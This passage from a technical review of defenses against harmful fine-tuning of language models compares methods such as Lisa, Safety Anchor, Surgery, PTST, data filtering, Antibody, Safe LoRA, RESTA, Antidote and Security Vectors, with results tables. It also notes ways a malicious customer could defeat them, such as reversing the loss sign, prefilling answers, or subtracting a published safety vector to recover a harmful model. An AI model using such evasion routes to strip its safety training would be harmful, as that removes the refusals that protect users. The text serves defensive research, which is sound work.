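Without the penalty, each phase undoes the other, so the result depends on which one ran last. With a strong penalty, the weight settles near 2, a compromise between the two losses. Real phases are too short to undo each other completely, but each still pulls the weights toward the minimum of its own loss.

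*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested Lisa on Llama-2-7B with uploads that were 20% harmful. Averaged over four tasks, Lisa lowered the harmful score from 33.6 to 15.3, and task performance fell from 62.6 to 61.0. Lisa needs refusal data and control over both the loss and the order of training. It also needs a copy of the weights from the end of the previous phase, but not a separate reference model.

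### Safety Anchor: fixing the response to a few harmful questions

Lisa's proximal term limits how far the weights move, but a small move can still be harmful. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights close to the original. Between steps 60 and 600, its distance from the original hardly changed (0.90 to 0.88), but its harmful score rose from 8 to 73. By comparison, learning a harmless task moved the weights by more than 2. A model has so many weights that training can find a harmful combination without moving them far.

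Lu and colleagues therefore put their penalty at the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it chooses the next token. The score for a token $t$ is

$$\text{Score}(t) = h^{\top} w_t,$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_t$ is a fixed list of numbers for that token. Many different changes inside the model could make it comply with a harmful question, but with $w_t$ fixed, all of them have to change $h$. The tuning loss becomes

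$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| h_\theta(x'_k) - h_{\text{ref}}(x'_k) \right\|^2.$$

The $x'_k$ are $K$ harmful questions, which Lu and colleagues call safety anchors. For each one, the provider records the original model's final hidden state $h_{\text{ref}}$ before the job starts. During tuning, the penalty grows as the current state $h_\theta$ moves away from $h_{\text{ref}}$. The defaults are eight anchors and $\lambda = 50$.

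Lu and colleagues tested Safety Anchor on Llama3.1-8B, fine-tuned for 20 passes through uploaded data that was 10% harmful. The harmful score averaged 70.7 over four tasks without a defense, 52.5 with Lisa, 25.1 with constrained fine-tuning and 5.7 with Safety Anchor. Average task performance was almost the same with Safety Anchor as with no defense. Even one randomly chosen anchor lowered the harmful score on SST2 from 67.8 to about 6, apparently because the original model's final hidden states are similar for different harmful questions. Their average squared distance from the anchor's hidden state was about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless questions.

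The penalty worked only at the last layer. When Lu and colleagues applied it to earlier layers, the harmful score stayed above 50, presumably because later layers could learn to undo its effect.

Like constrained fine-tuning, Safety Anchor mainly protects how an answer begins, because the hidden state it constrains, at the end of the question, determines the answer's first token. But constrained fine-tuning limits changes to the customer's own answers, including harmless ones, whereas Safety Anchor penalizes changes only on the provider's harmful questions. This probably explains why Safety Anchor interferes less with short answers. In Lu and colleagues' tests, SST2 accuracy was 94.6% without a defense, 94.2% with Safety Anchor and 93.1% with constrained fine-tuning.

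Both methods could be vulnerable if users can write the first words of the model's answer, since that takes the model past the point they protect. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Safety Anchor does not directly prevent jailbreaks. Their claim that it preserves refusals however the rest of the model changes is too strong, because the penalty competes with the customer's loss and protected the model poorly when $\lambda$ was 5 or less.

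### Surgery: changing where the model directs its attention

Surgery also adds a penalty to the loss, but it acts on attention heads, the components that decide how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first, even when its meaning is irrelevant. Researchers call this an attention sink. For each head $h$, *Surgery* computes the average attention that goes to the sink and compares it on two kinds of data:

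$$d_h = \alpha_h(X_{\text{harmful}}) - \alpha_h(X_{\text{refusal}})$$

The first term is the head's sink attention on harmful questions with harmful answers, and the second is its sink attention on harmful questions with refusals. The paper's hypothesis is that heads with a positive difference are the ones that learn harmful behavior. The tuning loss therefore penalizes positive differences and ignores negative ones:

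$$f(w) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \max(0, d_h)$$

Here $f(w)$ is the customer's loss, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads, and $\lambda$ is 300 by default. If a head gives the sink 60% of its attention on harmful answers and 50% on refusals, the difference is 0.1, and training reduces it. A head with the opposite pattern adds nothing to the penalty.

In the main test, full fine-tuning of Llama3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 GSM8K examples, of which 10% were harmful, gave these results:

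| Method | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy | Hours per job | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 27.6 | 64.7 | 0.19 | 97 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 17.6 | 67.6 | 0.28 | 114 |
| Lisa | 14.8 | 69.5 | 0.42 | 148 |
| Surgery | 8.9 | 68.5 | 0.24 | 102 |

Surgery also lowered the harmful score from 27.3 to 8.2 on Gemma2-9B and from 27.3 to 11.3 on Qwen2.5-14B.

The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than the results, so the penalty may well work for some other reason. In models tuned with Lisa, raising the harmful share of the data from zero to half increased the number of heads with a positive difference only from 553 to 580. The paper also reports switching those heads off, but describes the outcome once as lowering harmfulness and once as raising it.

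Surgery needs both refusals and harmful answers throughout the job, which is more than Safety Anchor requires. The provider's and customer's harmful examples also came from the same public collection, which makes the test easier.

### Changing the prompt between training and serving

Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST) does not change the loss function. It leaves the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adds it when the model is served, which goes against the usual advice to keep training and use as similar as possible.

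Lyu and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K with different prompts and then tested it on 400 direct harmful requests. They counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest of five harm ratings.

| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in serving | Harmful answers (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11.00 | 33.39 |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08 | 33.51 |
| Yes | No | 6.83 | 31.59 |
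| No | Yes | 1.08 | 30.00 |

Surprisingly, a safety prompt reduced safety most when it was used in both training and serving. Lyu and colleagues say they don't understand the mechanism well, but they suggest that a tuned model becomes least safe on inputs with the same format as its training data. If every math problem in that data follows the safety prompt, the model may learn to answer whatever follows the prompt. Serving with a differently worded safety prompt didn't solve the problem, so the safety prompt has to be left out of training.

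PTST gave similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's tuning service. Using a safety prompt only in serving, rather than in both tuning and serving, cut harmful answers from 27% to 4.5% and lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 72.4%. The test needed only a customer's ability to format their own data and prompts. PTST therefore requires very little control of the tuning job but does require control of serving.

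Lyu and colleagues considered a well-meaning customer and attackers who can only send requests to that customer's model. A customer who wants a harmful model would omit the safety prompt if the service allowed it. A provider that serves the model itself could add the prompt to every request, but these experiments don't show whether that would be enough after a customer uploads harmful training data.

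### Filtering and reweighting the upload

The most obvious defense is to remove harmful examples before training. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a classifier missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. At those rates, filtering an upload of 900 harmless and 100 harmful examples would let about 8 harmful examples through and remove about 33 harmless ones, leaving about 875 examples for training, less than 1% of them harmful.

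Leaving only 8 harmful examples in the data should help considerably. In the SST2 results given earlier, the harmful score was 21.9 with 50 harmful examples and 1.3 with none, so with 8 it would probably be much closer to 1.3. However, many experiments use the same classifier to filter the data and to calculate the harmful score. Training on the 8 examples the classifier misses might lead the model to give harmful answers of a kind the classifier also misses when scoring, so the measured score could be too low.

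Losing 33 harmless examples out of 900 would hardly matter to most customers, but it could matter to a security company or a poison-control service, whose legitimate examples look dangerous and may make up most of the false alarms.

Checking examples one by one has known limits, since an upload can weaken refusals even when every example in it looks harmless.

Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning (SAFT) uses the whole upload to find harmful examples. According to the survey, it factorizes the model's internal representations of the examples and identifies the harmful ones using a singular vector, one of the main directions in which the representations vary. If harmful questions were mixed into a set of math problems, for instance, they might stand out along that direction. SAFT still produces a filtered dataset, so the training itself doesn't need to change.

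SEAL trains a model to rank the examples in an upload by how much they would damage safety, then keeps a fixed share of them and drops the most damaging. Nguyen and colleagues object that a provider would have to train a new ranking model for every upload and choose the share without knowing how much of the data is harmful. A provider that kept 800 of 1,000 examples would discard at least 100 harmless ones if 100 were harmful, and would keep at least 100 harmful ones if 300 were.

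The Bayesian Data Scheduler estimates how likely each example is to be safe and weights the example accordingly in training, instead of applying a fixed cutoff. An example with a weight of 0.05 has a twentieth of its normal influence, so misjudging a harmless example does less damage than deleting it would. The method updates its estimates during training and doesn't need to simulate an attack. But the provider has to control the training as well as the dataset, because the method changes how much each example contributes to the loss.

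### Antibody: preparing the model and then weighting the data

Antibody combines this kind of weighting with special alignment before the job. In the alignment stage, Nguyen and colleagues minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_t \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{refusal}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(\theta_{\text{pert}}).$$

The first term is the usual alignment loss. The second is essentially Booster's penalty. Antibody's addition is to adjust its weight $\lambda_t$ at every step. If $g_a$ is the gradient of the alignment loss and $g_s$ is the gradient of the sharpness penalty, Nguyen and colleagues' choice works out to

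$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\; \xi - \frac{g_s \cdot g_a}{\|g_s\|^2}\right\},$$

with $\xi = 5$. When ordinary alignment already reduces the penalty, the two gradients point in similar directions and $\lambda_t$ falls. When they conflict, it rises.

The third term simulates one harmful step, giving the weights $\theta_{\text{pert}}$, and trains the model to prefer a generic refusal even there. This prepares it for the tuning stage, where Antibody uses the model's own preference for refusing to judge the customer's data. For each question $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, it compares the customer's answer with a generic refusal $y_r$:

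$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

The weight $w_i$ sets how much example $i$ counts in a batch of $B$ examples, and $\tau$, which is 1 by default, controls how uneven the weights are. In a batch with three harmless examples that score 2 and one harmful example that scores −2, the harmless ones each get a weight of about 0.33 and the harmful one gets 0.006. Ordinary training would give all four a weight of 0.25.

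The weights in a batch always add up to 1, so Antibody can make a harmful example count less only by making other examples count more. In a batch of only harmful examples, their combined weight would be the same as in ordinary training. Nguyen and colleagues tested uploads with up to 25% harmful data, where almost every batch of 16 has plenty of harmless examples. An upload of only harmful examples would be much harder for the weighting to handle, although the special alignment would still offer some resistance.

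They measured what each part contributes by adding them one at a time, using Llama-2-7B and a GSM8K upload that was 20% harmful:

| Defense | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| Alignment with the sharpness penalty | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| The same, plus weighting during tuning | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| The same, plus the refusal term in alignment | 1.24 | 15.07 |

Both stages matter. The comparison has no row for weighting on an ordinarily aligned model, the result a host would most want to see. Weighting could work there in principle, since any chat model that refuses a harmful question gives the refusal a relatively high probability. But the last row suggests that the weights are more reliable when alignment has prepared the model for them.

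Antibody did less well on the general instructions in AlpacaEval, where its harmful score was 24.2, compared with 11.4 for Lisa. Combining older methods came close to Antibody overall. When Nguyen and colleagues aligned models with Booster and tuned them with Lisa, the combination averaged 1.8 over three tasks on Llama-2-7B, compared with 1.3 for Antibody, and 2.7 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 4.7 for Antibody. Much of the benefit may therefore come from defending during both alignment and tuning, whichever methods a provider chooses.

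Antibody's alignment stage took 5.8 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary alignment. The weighting then lengthened each tuning job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours.

### What each method needs from the provider

The label "fine-tuning-stage defense" covers methods with quite different requirements:

| Method | Must control | Data needed besides the upload | Model needed besides the one in training |
|---|---|---|---|
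| Constrained fine-tuning | Loss | None | Original chat model |
| *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* | Loss | Harmful questions | Chat and base models |
| SafeInstr | Data | Refusals | None |
| Lisa | Loss and order of training | Refusals | None, only saved weights |
| Safety Anchor | Loss | A few harmful questions | Original chat model, used once |
| Surgery | Loss | Refusals and harmful answers | None |
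| PTST | Prompts in training and serving | None | None |
| Classifier filter | Data | None | Classifier |
| SAFT | Data | None for the training itself | A model to represent the examples |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | Weight of each example | Alignment dataset | None |
| Antibody | Alignment, then the weight of each example | Refusals and harmful answers | None, but the starting model must be specially aligned |

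Filters need the least control, because anyone who handles the dataset before training can run one without access to the tuning job, including a careful customer or an outside company. PTST requires control after the job ends, and Antibody requires it before the job starts. A host that receives a finished chat model would first have to put it through Antibody's alignment stage. SafeInstr fits its label better, but the provider can still add the refusals to the file and then run an ordinary job.

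All the methods in the table depend on the training settings, though none works mainly through them. In *Surgery*'s tests without a defense, the harmful score was 14.8 at a learning rate of 0.0000005, 27.6 at ten times that rate and 43.2 at a hundred times. GSM8K accuracy was highest at the middle rate. With the Surgery defense, the harmful score rose from 8.9 to 23.3 at the highest rate, where accuracy collapsed with or without the defense. A provider that fixes a moderate learning rate therefore limits the damage and keeps its other defenses within the range where researchers have tested them.

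Some defenses apply stricter settings to only part of the model. The survey describes ML-LR, which lowers the learning rate for the parts where safety is most fragile, and several methods that freeze the layers or weights most important for refusing. Freezing has a similar weakness to a distance limit, because training may still produce harmful behavior by changing the weights that aren't frozen. Lu and colleagues restricted training to a very small, randomly chosen set of directions, and the training still restored harmful behavior in every trial.

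### When the customer writes the training loop

These defenses assume that the provider decides how training works, but services differ in how much they let the customer decide. When Lyu and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's service chose the batch size and learning-rate multiplier for one experiment, and the researchers set both for another. So customers of a major closed vendor could already control more than the data, contrary to the survey's assumption.

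Lower-level services give customers much more control. With Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, customers write their own training loop, and the company's computers carry out the individual operations, such as calculating gradients and updating a LoRA adapter. This suits researchers who want to try new training methods, and it also lets customers decide the order of the data, the learning rate and the number of steps.

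A provider that offers this much freedom can't rely on constrained fine-tuning, Lisa, Surgery, Safety Anchor or Antibody's weighting, because they all change a calculation that the customer now controls. The provider could offer them as options, which a careful customer might use. It could also add its own penalty to every update, since the gradients still pass through its computers, but then it would no longer be training the model as the customer's code specified, which defeats the purpose of the service.

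The provider can still filter the examples, since they also pass through its computers, but filtering becomes less reliable when the customer controls the loss. A filter would accept harmful questions paired with refusals as safety data, and training on them with the usual loss would strengthen the model's refusals. If the customer reverses the sign of the loss, the same examples train the model to stop refusing. To catch this, the provider would have to check both the examples and what the customer's code does with them.

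The provider can still use PTST if it serves the finished model and controls its prompt. If the customer can download the trained adapter and run it elsewhere, the provider loses that control too.

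## Whether repair after fine-tuning needs only the weights

Post-fine-tuning defenses can be used by a defender who has the tuned model but had no control over its tuning. Most need more than the tuned weights, because it is hard to tell from those alone which changes taught the customer's task and which weakened the refusals. To separate the two, these defenses usually compare the tuned model with an earlier version or run it on harmful examples.

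### Safe LoRA: projecting suspicious updates

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, begin with the same subtraction as LoX. For each layer that the customer's job updated, they take the difference $V$ between the chat and base weights. They treat $V$ as a safety direction and project the job's update $\Delta W$ onto it, but only in layers that look suspicious:

$$\hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W \leftarrow \hat{C}\,\Delta W \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{\langle \Delta W, \hat{C}\Delta W \rangle}{\|\Delta W\| \, \|\hat{C}\Delta W\|} < \tau$$

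The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the update and its projection. It is close to 1 when most of the update already lies along the safety direction. If the cosine falls below the threshold $\tau$, the projection replaces the update. Projecting more layers makes the model safer but lowers task performance more.

Suppose a layer has only two weights and alignment moved them by $V = (2, 0)$. An update of $(3, 4)$ has the projection $(3, 0)$, and the cosine between the two is 0.6. This is above a threshold of 0.35, so Safe LoRA leaves the update unchanged. An update of $(1, 4)$ has the projection $(1, 0)$ and a cosine of about 0.24, so Safe LoRA replaces it with $(1, 0)$. The discarded part, $(0, 4)$, may have contained harmful changes, but also much of what the layer learned about the customer's task.

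The cosine in this test can never be negative, so it doesn't distinguish an update that extends the change alignment made from one that reverses it. An update of $(-2, 0)$ would completely undo the alignment in the example, yet its cosine is 1 and Safe LoRA would keep it. LoX is based on the hypothesis that fine-tuning weakens refusals through this kind of reversal. The two methods use the same matrix but are based on nearly opposite assumptions about where the damage lies.

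Hsu and colleagues prefer a faster formula, $C = VV^{\top}/\|V\|$, which takes 0.009 seconds per layer to compute instead of 2.2. They describe it as an approximation, but its effect is rather different from that of the exact formula. If $V$ is a square matrix with an inverse, the exact formula gives the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. The faster one scales each part of the update according to how far alignment moved the weights in that direction, so the update shrinks toward zero where alignment moved them only slightly. This may be why the faster formula gave better results, with a harmfulness rating of 1.055 on one dataset, compared with 1.18 for the exact formula.

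The main results for Llama-2-7B-chat are below. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the original chat model scored 1.058.

| Tuning data | Harmfulness, no repair | Harmfulness, Safe LoRA | Performance, no repair | Performance, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.055 | 4.54 (MT-Bench) | 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.297 | 50.7% (summary quality) | 49.8% |
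| About 50,000 Alpaca examples | 2.25 | 1.09 | 5.06 (MT-Bench) | 5.62 |

In the first row's test, Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, and the repaired model scored almost the same as the original chat model, which had a rating of 6.31 on MT-Bench (a 1-to-10 scale for conversational answers). This is less impressive than it looks, because deleting the update would have given the same result. The dialogue test is more informative because there was a task to preserve. The original model's summaries scored only 34%, so the repaired model had kept nearly everything it learned. Hsu and colleagues projected only about 11% of the layers in that test, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35%.

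Safe LoRA did much worse in another group's test. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the paper's own method on three fine-tuned chat models. The harmful score averaged 43.5 without a repair and 44.5 with Safe LoRA. Task accuracy also hardly changed, as expected if most layers had passed the threshold test and been left unchanged. If so, the problem may be the threshold and not the method, but a host would have to find the right threshold for each model.

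Safe LoRA needs no data, but it needs both the base and chat weights. When the developer has published only the chat model, a defender can train a copy of it on harmful examples and use that copy in place of the base model. Hsu and colleagues found that this gave harmfulness ratings very similar to those with the base model.

### RESTA: adding back a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, assume that fine-tuning does reverse part of the alignment. They write the tuned weights as

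$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}},$$

where $\delta_{\text{task}}$ is the useful change and $\lambda$ is the unknown amount of safety lost. Their repair, RESTA, adds some of the safety vector back:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

If the job removed 0.6 of the vector and the defender adds 0.5, a loss of 0.1 remains. Since nobody can measure $\lambda$ directly, the defender has to choose $\gamma$ by trial. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 0.5 for every task.

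To get $\delta_{\text{safe}}$, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a copy of the chat model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. They didn't use the difference between the chat and base weights because, as with LoX, it reflects more than safety training. Adding $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ to a tuned model subtracts the weight changes that the harmful training made to the copy. RESTA can also reset a random 30% of the fine-tuning job's weight changes to zero and enlarge the rest to compensate.

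RESTA was tested on Llama-2-7B-chat after tuning on five harmless datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming, and math. On three existing safety tests, RESTA reduced the share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. Task scores fell by an average of 2.4% of their value with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. The largest drop, from 15.9 to 14.6, was in programming after LoRA tuning.

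On the group's own safety test, the share fell from 33.6% to 12.2% for the model fine-tuned with LoRA. The 100 questions used to build the vector came from that test, so the results on the other three tests are better evidence. However, all the tuning data was harmless, so the experiments provide little evidence about cases where a customer uploads harmful examples on purpose.

One safety vector worked for all five tasks, although LoRA and full fine-tuning needed separate ones. A host could therefore compute a vector once for each chat model and fine-tuning method and reuse it for every customer. It could also share the vector with others, who would need only their tuned weights to repair their models. But anyone with the vector could subtract it from the chat model and recover the harmful copy.

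Two later methods are designed to add less to the tuned weights. *LSSF* (2026) also builds its vector from a harmfully tuned model but extracts only the low-rank part related to safety, because the rest can impair general ability. SPECTRA, the method in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), takes from the original chat model a direction associated with refusal and writes it into the tuned weights. It needs no further training, and the paper reports that refusal directions carry over between models tuned from the same original.

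### Antidote: setting weights to zero

Antidote, by Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, doesn't need an earlier version of the model. (It is unrelated to AntiDote, which trains a model before release.) It looks for the weights that matter most when the tuned model processes harmful text and sets them to zero. To find them, it borrows a formula from research on shrinking models:

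$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{X \in D} |w_j| \cdot \|X_j\|$$

Here $D$ is a harmful dataset, $w_j$ is one weight, and $X_j$ is the input that this weight multiplies. A weight scores highly if it has a large magnitude and often receives large inputs. For instance, a weight of 0.5 with an average input of size 4 scores 2.0, while a weight of −2 with an average input of size 0.1 scores 0.2. Antidote would remove the first weight before the second, even though the first has a smaller magnitude. By default, it removes the highest-scoring 20% of weights, or 5% for GSM8K.

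Repair after fine-tuning is meant to work regardless of how the harmful weights arose. On GSM8K, raising the learning rate of the tuning job from 0.00001 to 0.001 increased the harmful score from 64.4 to 77.3 with Lisa, but only from 65.6 to 68.8 with Antidote, which repairs the model after tuning. When a customer's task needs long training, repair also has an advantage over defenses applied earlier.

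In the default test, a Llama-2-7B model tuned on SST2 with 20% harmful data had a harmful score of 79.4. Antidote lowered it to 64.6, and task accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. When the learning rate was so low that tuning barely changed the model, the score was about 53, so Antidote undid a little over half of the damage. Accuracy fell more on GSM8K, from 21.9% to 16.1%. Removing more weights made the model safer but eventually much worse at the task. With 25% removed, the harmful score on SST2 was 57.0 and accuracy was 80.1%.

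Antidote's harmful dataset seems to matter less than the method's description suggests. Replacing it with harmless data raised the average harmful score only from 67.4 to 68.5. In a separate test, removing the largest weights without any data gave a score of 72.1, compared with 69.3 when 1,000 harmful examples guided the choice. Wang and colleagues found that adding random noise to every weight also reduced harmful answers, although enough noise destroyed task accuracy. Much of Antidote's effect may therefore come from disturbing the tuned model in general rather than from finding specifically harmful weights.

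These data-free versions are the closest thing to a repair that needs only the tuned weights, but they are also the crudest.

### Training on a single refusal

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repair a fine-tuned model by briefly fine-tuning it again. Their dataset is one question about getting past security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal, and the model trains on it 10 times.

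They chose the example from 256 harmful questions with refusals written by Llama-2-7B-chat. If $\pi_s$ is the model after training on candidate $s$, they looked for the candidate that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{harm}}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, \pi_s\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{task}}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, \pi_s\big),$$

leaving aside a regularization term. The first part is small when the repaired model responds to harmful questions as the original chat model did. The second is small when it handles the customer's task as the tuned model does. Choosing the example this way required the original model, harmful data and task data, but the paper prints the winning example, so other people can use it without repeating the search.

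The attack success rates before and after the repair were as follows:

| Model | Original | After tuning on 100 harmful examples | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The repaired models were safer than the originals, so the example did more than restore lost safety. When the tuning data combined GSM8K with 100 harmful examples, the repair reduced Llama's attack success rate from 93.6% to zero and left its math accuracy at 84.7%. The repair also worked when the attacker had anticipated it and included the same question with a harmful answer in the tuning data.

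Zhang and colleagues compare gradients to explain why one example is enough to restore safety. The gradient from one general refusal pointed in much the same directions as the average gradient over all the refusals, with an overlap between 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete. They also found that changing the weights along 20 or fewer directions restored safety. On this account, most refusals teach the model nearly the same thing. The choice of example still matters. On Llama-2-7B-chat, two general refusals brought the attack success rate to zero, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%.

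A model trained repeatedly on one refusal might start refusing everything. The scores on MMLU and MT-Bench hardly changed, so this doesn't seem to have happened, but neither test is designed to check whether a model refuses harmless questions. A security company should test for such refusals before using the repair, since its ordinary questions resemble the training example.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) also repairs models through further tuning, with less consistent results. Realignment sometimes made a model less safe if the attacker had tuned it with IA3, which rescales the model's internal activations, or with direct preference optimization. A host that receives a model tuned elsewhere may not know which method the customer used, so it should test the model both before and after the repair.

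Zhang and colleagues also repaired GPT-4.1 without access to its weights. They used OpenAI's tuning service, which requires at least 10 examples, and the attack success rate fell from 12.4% to zero. So this repair can work without the weights, as long as the vendor lets a customer tune the model again.

### Two repairs that start earlier

Security Vectors and Panacea carry the same label in the survey by Huang and colleagues, although neither can repair a finished model as designed.

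Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) developed Security Vectors in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*. They train a small LoRA component on 100 harmful examples, so that the chat model gives harmful answers whenever the component is switched on. The provider then keeps the component switched on but frozen during the customer's fine-tuning job, so that only the model's own weights change, and removes it afterward.

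This works because a model learns little from an answer it already predicts. Suppose the chat model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.001. The training signal on that token's score is proportional to $1 - 0.001$, or 0.999. If the component raises the probability to 0.99, the signal falls to about a hundredth of that. The customer's ordinary examples still produce a normal signal, because the component has not learned them.

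After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-chat gave answers with the worst harm rating to 55% of harmful questions. With Security Vectors, it gave none. When Zhou and colleagues mixed the harmful examples with a task of memorizing invented personal profiles, the protected model still learned all the profiles. The protection weakened when fine-tuning used five times the learning rate used to train the vectors, but retraining the vectors at the higher rate restored it.

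Security Vectors and RESTA use nearly the same component, the change that training on 100 harmful examples makes to a chat model. RESTA subtracts that change from a finished model, so it can repair a model that someone else tuned. Security Vectors has to be in place before the first training step and is switched off after tuning, so it can't repair a model that a customer tuned without it.

Panacea computes its correction inside the training loop. At each step, it finds the small change to the weights that would most increase the loss on harmful answers:

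$$\varepsilon_t = \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w_t)}{\|\nabla h(w_t)\|}$$

Here $h$ is the harmful loss and $\rho$ sets the size of the change. The training update then combines the customer's loss $g$ with a term that makes this correction more effective:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\Big(\nabla g(w_t) - \lambda\big(\nabla h(w_t + \varepsilon_t) - \nabla h(w_t)\big)\Big)$$

When the fine-tuning job ends, the provider adds the last $\varepsilon$ to the weights. Booster measures how much one step toward harmful answers would lower the harmful loss, while Panacea measures how much one step away from them would raise it.

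On GSM8K with 10% harmful data, Panacea lowered Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 45.8 to 20.1 and raised accuracy from 16.2% to 16.7%. On the three chat models used to test Safe LoRA, Panacea lowered the average harmful score from 43.5 to 23.7, compared with 30.5 for Antidote.

Nearly all the benefit comes from the final addition. Without it, the model trained with Panacea scored 44.3, almost as badly as one with no defense. Making $\lambda$ ten times smaller raised the final score only from 20.1 to 22.5. If $\lambda$ were zero, fine-tuning would proceed as usual, and a defender could compute the correction afterward from the tuned weights and some harmful examples. These results suggest that this version might keep much of the protection, and it would fit the post-fine-tuning label better than Panacea does as designed.

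### What each repair needs

The requirements differ a good deal within this one stage:

| Method | Models | Data | Control of the tuning job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote without data | Tuned | None | No |
| Antidote | Tuned | About 1,000 harmful examples or more | No |
| *Safety at One Shot* | Tuned, or a service that will tune it again | One published refusal | No |
| RESTA | Tuned and original chat | 100 harmful examples, once for each chat model | No |
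| Safe LoRA | Tuned, original chat and base | None, unless a harmful copy replaces the base model | No |
| Security Vectors | Original chat, before the job | 100 harmful examples | Yes |
| Panacea | The model in training | 1,000 harmful examples | Yes |

Whether a defender can meet these requirements depends mostly on whether the developer published the weights:

| Needed | Open-weight host | Company tuning on its own machines | Closed vendor's customer |
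|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Original chat weights | Yes, if it knows which model the customer started from | Yes | No |
| Base weights | If published | If published | No |
| Harmful dataset | Can collect one | Can collect one | Can collect one, but the vendor may reject it as an upload |
| Second tuning job | Yes | Yes | If the vendor allows it |
| Control of the original job | Only for jobs it runs | Yes | No |

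An open-weight host can assemble everything these defenses need for the fine-tuning jobs it runs itself. It has fewer options when a customer uploads a model tuned elsewhere, because it is too late to use Security Vectors or Panacea. The host may also not know which chat model the customer started from, and a vector computed from the wrong model would probably do more harm than good. Antidote and the single refusal avoid that problem.

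A company that downloads a chat model and fine-tunes it on its own machines is in a slightly better position than the host. It knows what happened to the weights because it chose the starting model and wrote or collected the data. It is more likely to lack expertise or a harmful dataset it may legally use. *Safety at One Shot* and Safe LoRA require the least from such a company, since neither needs a collection of harmful answers.

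Customers of a closed-model vendor can't edit the weights, so the only method in the table they can use is a second tuning job on refusals. The vendor holds every version of the model and could use any of the methods on their behalf.

### Willing and malicious owners

An owner who wants a safe model can repair it without central control, so the claim by Hossain and colleagues that repairs presuppose such control is too strong in this case. For example, a hospital that downloads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tunes it on clinical summaries can then train the tuned model on a refusal, or apply Safe LoRA with the published base weights, without asking Meta or anyone else.

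The claim is stronger for enforcement, since nobody can make the owner of a downloaded model repair it. The hospital will repair its model because it wants the model to refuse harmful requests. A person who tuned the same model to write phishing messages has no reason to repair it, and would keep the unrepaired copy if a repair tool ran automatically. A malicious owner can also detach add-ons such as *HyperSafe* (2026), which leaves the tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small network that scores each prompt for safety.

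Repair therefore depends on whether the person who deploys the tuned model wants it to be safe. That person may not be the one who supplied the data. If a malicious customer uploads harmful examples to a host, and the host serves the resulting model, the host can repair it before the customer sends any prompts. The host loses that opportunity if it lets the customer download the tuned weights before repairing them.

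An owner who is willing to repair a model must also know that it needs repair. Accuracy on the intended task gives little warning, so a small company that tuned on harmless data may never test its model's refusals. Solving this problem doesn't require central control either. The makers of popular tuning software could include a short safety test and a repair that run by default, and let users turn them off. This would reach many careless users but would not stop malicious ones, who could opt out.

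### The cost of repairing every model

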